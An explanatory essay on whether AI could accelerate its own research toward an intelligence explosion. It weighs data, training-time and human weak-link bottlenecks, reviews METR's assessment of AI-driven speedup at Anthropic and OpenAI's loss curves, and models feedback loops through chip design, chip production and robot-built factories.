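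Developers increasingly get around this by having models produce their own training data (synthetic data). This works best when a computer can check the answers, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. A model can attempt a huge number of mathematics problems, and the developer can train the next model on the correct solutions. Models can also practice tasks in a software environment that rewards success. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in four hours of practice, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

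Good environments are hard to build. Peter McIntyre, whose company makes them for several leading AI developers, told Transformer that the work depends on a small number of top experts, and that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

Davidson thinks these problems would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he considers three kinds of data shortage. A company may need more data of the kind it already has (quantity), better examples of the same skills (quality), or examples of skills missing from its data (coverage).

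He isn't worried about the amount of data. Better software, by definition, reaches the same ability with less computation and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

Data quality is a bigger problem. Developers have improved their data mainly by filtering out bad text and paying skilled people for good examples. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for training. These methods collect knowledge that people already have. Once AIs that do research are better than any human expert, they will have to create better examples than any they have seen, perhaps by thinking about each problem for a very long time. Davidson expects this to work, but it would use scarce computing power.

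The coverage problem comes from the AI researchers' own discoveries. Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it or using it. If AI researchers replaced the transformer with something better, no such material would exist for the replacement. Models need far more examples than people do to learn something new, so one clear write-up wouldn't be enough. The AI researchers might be worse than people at using their own inventions until they had generated many examples. Davidson calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax".

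He argues that both problems make every step harder by about the same amount. If each step was going to take less time than the one before, it still will when every step takes 50 percent longer. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress would then take about 26 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion, and doubling it in this example would mean about 34 months.

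This conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If the handicap grew by about a third with each doubling, it would cancel the acceleration. Davidson gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, but he has no measurements of it.

Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most progress in algorithms has been progress in data. If he is right, past gains relied on a stock of human knowledge that AI researchers would eventually exhaust, and the estimates of the returns to research effort, *r*, may also be too high. Davidson accepts that better data may explain much of the past progress, but replies that in many areas the data is already close to the best that people can produce. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, he argues, the effect is probably small.

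He is less confident about how soon the loop could start. Models have plenty of code to learn from but few records of good research judgment. If practice on some research tasks doesn't help much with others, developers may have to create data for nearly every part of the job before AI can take it over.

### Better at research but not at other work

A population of AI researchers could also become extremely good at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this would happen if they worked in isolation. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

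Reed starts from the premise that nobody gets good at most things without practice. For most jobs, the internet contains advice and commentary but no record of someone doing the work. He compares training a model on this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Software is an exception because the code programmers post online is the work itself. Learning more from each example doesn't solve the problem if there are no examples.

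Reed doubts that simulations could fill the gap, because AI researchers couldn't reliably tell whether simulated practice had worked. Even in programming, he notes, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. He also thinks some of the necessary information doesn't exist until a product reaches the market and customers decide whether they like it.

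Davidson replies that a way of learning can transfer to new subjects even when the skills it produces don't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method of learning works for both games. The transformer, designed for text, also handles images, sound and robot control. AI researchers could develop a better way of learning on some digital tasks, then test it on very different ones and on a few real jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the data would cover more than 300 years of experience.

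Reed expects this to take much longer. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to gather enough recordings, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. Many such delays could add several years. Companies may also refuse to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors. Davidson thinks AI developers could persuade them by training a separate model for each company that its competitors couldn't use. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

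Reed and Davidson disagree less about the growth of the AI population. Reed mainly claims that automating AI research won't quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. The AI researchers could still multiply and improve at their own work. Reed thinks a lack of data would slow that too, because research relies on practical knowledge that nobody has written down. But an AI company can watch its own research succeed or fail every day, which it can't do with the work of most other businesses.

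Cunningham and colleagues build this difference into their economic model. They separate narrow ability, which helps improve AI algorithms, from broad ability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow kind. Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency speeds up further gains in efficiency by 15 percent, but reduces the benefit that a given gain has for broad ability by 19 percent. After each doubling, broad ability would improve at

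1.15 × 0.81 ≈ 0.93

times its previous rate. AI research would keep speeding up while progress everywhere else slowed down.

Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow abilities than in broad ones. They admit that this division is too clean, since the narrow abilities probably include much of mathematics and programming, where computers can check the results. Progress could also suddenly broaden if the AI researchers discovered a much better way to learn from few examples.

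Companies' incentives will affect how long the gap lasts. According to *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), when tasks can't easily replace one another, investment goes to the tasks with little data, because they hold back the rest, and automation keeps spreading. If tasks can replace one another more easily, investment may instead go to the tasks that already have the most data, and automation could stay limited to a few tasks.

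### Waiting three months for each model

A leading model currently takes about three months to train, however good the data. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months of research, and each generation does research twice as fast as the one before. If training took no time, infinitely many generations would fit into two years, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. The table adds a three-month training run to each generation.

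| Generation | Months of research | Months including training | Total months without training | Total months with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 24 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 21 | 30 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 34.5 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 3.02 | Just under 24 | 54 |

By the tenth generation, research takes less than a day, but training the next model still takes three months. This limits the AI to four generations a year, however fast its researchers become. If each generation doubled the number of AI workers, the population would grow at most 16-fold a year. At that pace, a population of 200,000 would reach 3.2 million after one year and 51 million after two.

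Ord thinks a lower limit on generation time is a particularly likely way for acceleration to end. In the explosion he describes, growth speeds up while AI takes over the research and shortens each generation, then continues at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off as AI approaches some other limit. This could still be dangerous, because even if AI progress became only ten times as fast and accelerated no further, each year would bring a decade of advances.

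Training runs could also get shorter, as Davidson explains in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough research note. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company would normally use the gain to train a smarter model, but it could instead train an equally good one in half the time. Davidson estimates that software efficiency has to double about five times for research to become twice as fast. A sixth doubling would halve the training time as well, so the whole cycle would speed up only about 20 percent more slowly than if training were instant.

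Training causes longer delays if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Davidson modeled this case by assuming that software efficiency initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as it did when he wrote. The table shows how many months pass before his equations reach infinity, which he uses as a convenient marker for the end of the explosion.

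| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining roughly doubles or triples the time in most of these cases, but growth still accelerates in all of them. Growth can keep accelerating only because training gets faster and faster in the model. Ord expects the training time to reach a minimum, and Davidson agrees that retraining could cause a much longer delay if companies can't divide the work among enough chips.

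Companies can avoid some of the waiting by repeatedly improving an existing model, for example with better tools or a little more training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much a model can improve this way. Ord is skeptical of the fastest loops, such as an agent that keeps redesigning the software around it, because they change only a small part of what makes the agent good at research.

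Three-month training runs would delay smarter models more than they would delay growth in the number of copies, because finding a way to run the current model with less compute would allow more copies to work right away.

### The last 5 percent

Amdahl's law also applies to work that only people can do. If AI could do 95 percent of research, but people still had to do the other 5 percent at their usual speed, research as a whole could go at most 20 times as fast.

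Economists call tasks like the remaining 5 percent "weak links". Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a person with a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but isn't 100 million times as productive. A person still has to decide which equations are worth solving, even though a computer can solve them almost instantly.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use American data to study how much weak links matter. They estimate that 87 percent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if businesses had kept using machines for the same set of tasks as in 1950, even with all the improvements in the machines. The estimate is rough, because they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a method they call heroic.

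In their simulations of the future, economic growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy starts to automate as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. These dates are for the entire economy. AI research could be automated sooner because nearly all of it happens on computers.

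The ceiling on research depends on how easily extra work on automated tasks can make up for a shortage of work on the others. If *s* is the share of research that needs people, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, then for values of σ below 1

maximum speedup = (1/s)^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The twentyfold limit assumes that σ is 0.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a central value of 0.61 and reports that other models of AI-driven growth use values from 0.5 to 0.67. The table shows the limits these values imply if people keep doing the same amount of the remaining work.

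| Share that needs people | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 5 times | 12 times | 26 times |
| 5 percent | 20 times | 110 times | 440 times |
| 1 percent | 100 times | 1,300 times | 11,000 times |

A small change in either number greatly changes the limit. The estimates of σ also come largely from the wider economy, so Davidson's doubts about using such figures for AI research apply here too. Human researchers freed by automation could move to the remaining tasks, which would raise every limit in the table.

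In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) writes that recursive self-improvement requires that AI keep building its successors, that each successor bring larger gains than the last, and that the process not lose efficiency. He expects AI to become central to AI research, but he also expects added agents and computing power to produce more and more repetition and waste. Progress would then be closer to linear than exponential.

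His main example is that agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model with a better score isn't always more useful, and a change that improves one ability can damage another. He says that in the later stages of training, more than 90 percent of the difficulty is gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

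The TasteVal results partly support Lambert, since Claude Opus 5.0 was only about half as efficient when it couldn't see its scores. His broader argument is weaker. He cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's claim that science gets harder as it advances, with evidence that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence about a research workforce that can double in months, and the estimates of *r* already account for ideas getting harder to find.

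The best reply to the weak-links argument is that the share of work that needs people can shrink. In the middle column of the table, cutting that share from 5 percent to 1 percent raises the ceiling from about 110 times to 1,300 times. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an explosion in software and hardware together could overcome such bottlenecks if automation spread fast enough. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

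Work that needs people could therefore stop the acceleration, but only if AI never learned to do some essential part of it or people chose to keep that part for themselves. For example, a law requiring human approval of every new model would limit the pace however capable AI became. A shortage of data is less likely to stop the loop once it is running than to delay its start or leave the AI population much better at AI research than at other work. Training time could prevent endless acceleration, but even if each run still took three months, a workforce that doubled with every new model could grow from a city's worth of AI workers to a country's worth within two years.

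## Is AI already speeding up its own improvement?

AI companies already use their own models for much of the work of building the next ones. Chan and colleagues collect the companies' figures, which give some evidence on whether the self-improvement loop has started. At Anthropic, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and engineering work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI reports using AI in practically every part of the company, including training and evaluating new models, and Google reports using it in almost all work that involves writing code.

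### Shares, lines of code and surveys

None of these figures measures how fast the research is going. If the 26 percent took people no time and everything else went at its old pace, Amdahl's formula would give a speedup of 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times. The true speedup could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74 percent, or smaller, because people have to check the AI's work and some of it may never have been done otherwise.

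The share of code written by AI is even less informative. An 80 percent share could mean that engineers write as much as they used to and AI adds four lines for each of theirs, so the company produces five times as much code. It could also mean that AI writes four-fifths of the code the engineers would otherwise have written themselves, with no increase in the total.

Anthropic also reports that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but its *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity rather than quality. Tom's Hardware describes an internal Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times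 as fast in April 2026. That is a large improvement in one skill, but it speeds up research only to the extent that researchers were waiting for such code to run. Anthropic published these unaudited figures days after filing to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI said in July 2026, in a statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research computing power going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't have ended above 100 percent. OpenAI evidently finds the agents worth the computing power, though we don't know how much they speed up its research.

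The most direct evidence of a speedup is staff's own estimates. Anthropic's technical staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fourfold gain should mean AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The author considers that very unlikely.

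There are good reasons to distrust such surveys. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic used in a February risk report and found that the results provided little evidence about the risk. It criticized the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no." An influential 2025 trial found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

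### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then examined Anthropic much more closely, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

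The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

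METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, based on the central estimate.

Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra writes that the redactions include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup. Cotra works at METR, but she didn't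 work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The size of the speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace of progress sustained before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, though it thought this more likely too high than too low, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold by July 15, but agrees that those models posed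 little risk of catastrophe.

### One speedup or two?

A doubling in the speed of AI progress could have an ordinary explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress at the frontier had already doubled in speed once, in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their progress sped up by about the same amount in late 2025, so the cause could be the same improvement in training, arriving a year later.

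Other data fit this explanation. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four measures of ability it examined, starting around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But it attributes the current pace mostly to AI, and this second claim is the one that depends on redacted evidence.

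Another possibility is that Anthropic's scores jumped once because it moved to a larger kind of model, Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit this explanation, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule it out. A forum user, dprkay (2026), replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the slope also increases to 1.63 times its earlier value. So even a fairly skeptical reading of the graph includes some acceleration, though less than a doubling of the slope.

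### OpenAI's loss record

Better evidence against a single delayed speedup comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published figures for how well its models predict text before any of the later training that teaches them to reason or use tools. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that the later methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict. He wants developers to use this measure of prediction as a basis for shared safety standards.

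Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so a lower number means better predictions. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to 47 percent.

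OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take five or six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old one.

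A sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean AI is improving seven times as fast, because the earlier rate was very low while OpenAI was making progress in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 but predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, as much as the first fitted line falls in more than three years.

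The measurement has other problems. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. The new tokens tend to be longer and so harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the change would hide some of the earlier progress and make the recent fall look more sudden. The test also uses only a small amount of text, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it's possible.

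Even so, the fall since February is hard to explain by reasoning training, because reasoning doesn't lower this kind of loss. Something has improved at an earlier stage of development, which could be better algorithms, more computing power or both. The curve can't show how much of the work AI did. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks efficiency gains, rather than added computing power, are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

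### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the overall pace at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more.

Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

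Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, the speed of discovery grows only with the square root of labor. Making discovery 2 to 3 times faster therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labor.

Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep the new pace. Cotra guesses that the labor speedup is now around 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times from their latest internal models. The two figures are surprisingly close, but Cotra's depends on an assumed formula and the staff's on the sort of self-report that METR distrusts.

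A tenfold speedup in this sense is worth more than having ten times as many people. Cotra compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

These figures are weak evidence about whether a shortage of experiments will stop growth later. Ten times the labor makes research 2.4 times as fast if σ is 0.71, which implies a low ceiling, and 3.2 times as fast if σ is 1, which implies none. Both speedups are close to Cotra's range, so the doubling can't show which value is right. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the doubling rules out only the strongest claims about bottlenecks, under which faster labor would hardly have mattered. He always found it more plausible that the shortage would come later.

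### The 15 percent test

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster while human labor, training computation and other outside inputs stay fixed. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

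The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, the same kind of ratio as *r*. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling every year, which makes it 1. The third comes from comparing ECI scores with the computation used to train each model. The slope is about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm, or roughly 4.5 points for each doubling. Nobody has measured the second, so they calculated how large it would have to be:

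1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15, or 15 percent per point.

Doubling algorithmic efficiency makes a model about 4.5 points better, where one point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. If each point adds around 15 percent to research effort, 4.5 points roughly double it, which is just enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next doubling.

The estimate of 9 percent comes from the staff survey. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent, and made them four times as productive by 2026. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so each point corresponds to a 9 percent gain in productivity, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would increase research effort by only about 47 percent.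 Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the true gain per point over this period may have been even further below 15 percent.

The newer report of a twelvefold speedup does not clearly reverse this result. Twelvefold over 16 points would be 17 percent per point, but the staff who reported the speedup were using models more advanced than Opus 4.8. If those models are even two points ahead of it, the average falls below 15 percent. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores have recently risen about 29 points a year, so a two-point gain takes less than a month.

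The average also hides any recent change. If the speedup rose from fourfold in April to twelvefold about half a year later, over perhaps 15 points, it grew 8 percent per point. If the April figure should have been twofold and the later one is right, it grew 13 percent per point. Errors in two informal surveys could therefore make the loop look weak or almost self-sustaining. These figures are estimates of how much faster people do their tasks, and total research effort rises by less because it also depends on experiments.

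The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, instead of threefold, when every stage of training is counted. OpenAI's hundredfold shift toward coding agents suggests that research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed. The table shows the threshold for different growth rates.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain per point needed |
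|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15 percent |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 13 percent |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7 percent |
| 3 times | 10 times | 32 percent |

Even a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration with the figures in the third row, but the loop would be far from that point with those in the last row. The choice of row matters more than anything we could learn from the staff surveys.

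Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the gain per point without relying on self-reported productivity. The gain equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that compares the value of better models with that of more copies. Older studies estimate that number at between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would reach the 15 percent threshold when about half its research budget went to running AI researchers. At 0.15, even spending the whole budget this way wouldn't quite be enough. No company publishes that share, and the older studies may not apply to today's models.

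### Acceleration that may not sustain itself

Anthropic is very probably improving its models faster than it did before late 2025, and AI is probably a large part of the reason. OpenAI's loss record makes it less likely that this is limited to one company or one index. But nobody has shown that the acceleration could sustain itself. It happened while computing power kept growing, so we can't infer from it what would happen if the number of chips stayed fixed. METR's graph also shows the rate of progress changing once. A self-sustaining loop would make the line steeper again and again, and one year of noisy scores is too little to show whether that is happening.

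Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This would be important if true, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Cunningham and colleagues expect diminishing returns at least when agents work alone on improving an algorithm, because they often make quick gains and then stop finding more. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal results suggest otherwise, since models were rapidly getting better at choosing experiments.

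Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson now thinks full automation of AI research is much closer than he used to think, but he has only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress will then keep accelerating. He says that could still go either way. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects fully automated research to make it two to three times as fast.

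## How far could growth go if AI could also build hardware?

With a fixed stock of chips, better software can increase the number of AI workers only until the improvements run out or a shortage of experiments slows the search for more. More chips would help with both problems. People design and make the chips for now, but if AI took over that work too, growth could continue after software improvements alone could no longer sustain it.

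### Better chips, then more chips

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two hardware feedback loops. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, whose machines print circuits onto chips. Existing factories then make better chips, which can run more AI engineers. In the chip production loop, AI-controlled robots also do the physical work, from mining materials to building and running factories, so both the number and the quality of chips grow.

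| Loop | Work AI must take over | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50 percent |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Months to adapt factories, then many months to print enough chips | About 65 percent |
| Chip production | All labor in the supply chain | Years to build new factories | About 80 percent |

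Delays also vary within each loop. Factories can often start printing a new Nvidia design right away, but ASML has to build an improved machine and a chipmaker has to install it before it can print anything.

Forethought expects AI to take over software first, then chip design, and finally chip production. An AI company can record its own researchers at work, but chip engineers work elsewhere, pass on much of what they know through apprenticeship, and have to test their ideas in the physical world. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

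The slower feedback loops, through hardware research and hardware production, are more likely to sustain growth than the software loop, partly because hardware research has had unusually high returns. Each doubling of spending on it has historically led to about five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys, compared with one or two doublings of efficiency in most estimates for AI software. That spending includes laboratories and equipment, so extra thinking alone would achieve less. Production could sustain growth too, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as materials don't become much harder to extract.

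Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and 90 percent for all three loops. These are rough judgments, and they leave out regulation and war.

The loops could also make growth uneven. In one scenario Forethought describes, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, progress slows, and growth then gradually picks up again as new chips and factories arrive. In another, software never accelerates by itself, and AI progress stays near its 2020–2024 pace for a while before the hardware loops speed it up. In the fastest scenario, the software explosion is so large that the resulting AIs find much quicker ways to build factories.

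### When the loops reinforce each other

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) put these loops into an economic model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Research in one field makes research in the others more productive, and a richer economy can pay for more research and more chips. They call growth explosive when the growth rate keeps rising. This happens if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In money terms, every dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

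A weak software loop can meet this condition with some help from hardware. Suppose the returns to research effort, *r*, are 0.7. Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, but the next doubling takes about 2.7 times as much work, so progress slows. If each doubling also led to 35 percent more chips, the workforce would grow by a factor of 2 × 1.35 = 2.7 and the pace would hold steady. With more chips than that, progress would accelerate. The chips would have to arrive in time, though, and factories that take years to build would lag far behind software doublings that take weeks.

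*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model by the same economists, reports that AI would need to take over only 13 percent of tasks, spread evenly across the economy, to make growth explosive. Automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes several times as much toward explosive growth as automating a task in making ordinary goods, because hardware research has suffered less from diminishing returns. In one simple simulation where AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

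These thresholds are surprisingly low, largely because the model uses an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which lets plentiful AI work on some tasks make up for scarce human work on others. Suppose AI takes over 13 percent of tasks and does a million times as much work on them. Total output rises sixfold if the elasticity is 1, but if it is 0.5, output can't rise by more than about 15 percent, however much work AI does. Jones assumes that tasks are weak links, as in the second case, and concludes that growth will speed up only after the vast majority of them have been automated.

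Davidson, Halperin and their coauthors agree that such bottlenecks matter, but argue that growth can still be explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, even though each set of automated tasks matters less as it becomes cheap. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly AI will learn the remaining tasks, and past data are little help in predicting that.

The six-year result calls for some caution because an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach very fast growth. Ord's argument about generation times applies more strongly here, because a loop that includes printing chips or building factories has a longer minimum delay than one that only changes software. Trammell's ceiling on parallel research could slow growth further.

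Part of the economic loop is already running inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues note that better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve the models. One company can expand this way without raising chip prices much, but if every company does it, they bid up prices until manufacturers can increase supply.

### Robots that build robots

Trammell and Korinek argue that automating research may not be enough to transform the economy, but that machines that can make more machines would raise growth dramatically even without new inventions. An ordinary factory boom is limited by the supply of workers. If factories could also make machines to do the workers' jobs, a larger economy could build the next round of factories faster.

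In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast such an economy could grow. He assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do, that it can therefore control robots, and that technology otherwise stays as it is. He uses American government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, which show, for example, how much metal, machinery and electricity it takes to make more machinery. If the economy put everything it could into growth, its physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, that output would double every 20 months.

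The robots are a small part of the cost. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces $30-an-hour labor around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the growth rate.

He also doesn't think minerals would stop the growth, since mining is only about 1 percent of output and could become much more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy much. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

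Binder also responds to the weak-links argument. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. He expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. His argument works better for construction or assembly than for jobs that take years of training, because the freed workers would need to be able to do the remaining work.

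The weaker part of the argument is its starting point. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in unfamiliar settings to an extremely drunk person's, but said they were improving rapidly. Binder thinks capable AI would fix this, since industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than human arms and have mainly lacked a competent controller. His tables also describe average American industries, and an advanced chip factory is far from average because it needs equipment that only a few companies know how to make.

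Growth could begin before the robots are ready, with AI directing human workers. *The industrial explosion* estimates that this might raise physical output about tenfold, by making workers twice as productive, running organizations three times as well, and doubling the number of people in manual work. Some of the extra workers would be people who had lost office jobs to AI.

### Electricity, construction and money

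The world's stock of AI computing power has been doubling every seven months, which is faster than Binder's fully automated economy would double. It can grow this fast because AI still uses a small share of the world's factory space, electricity and investment, so it can draw more of them from other uses. As AI's share grows, there will be less left to draw from.

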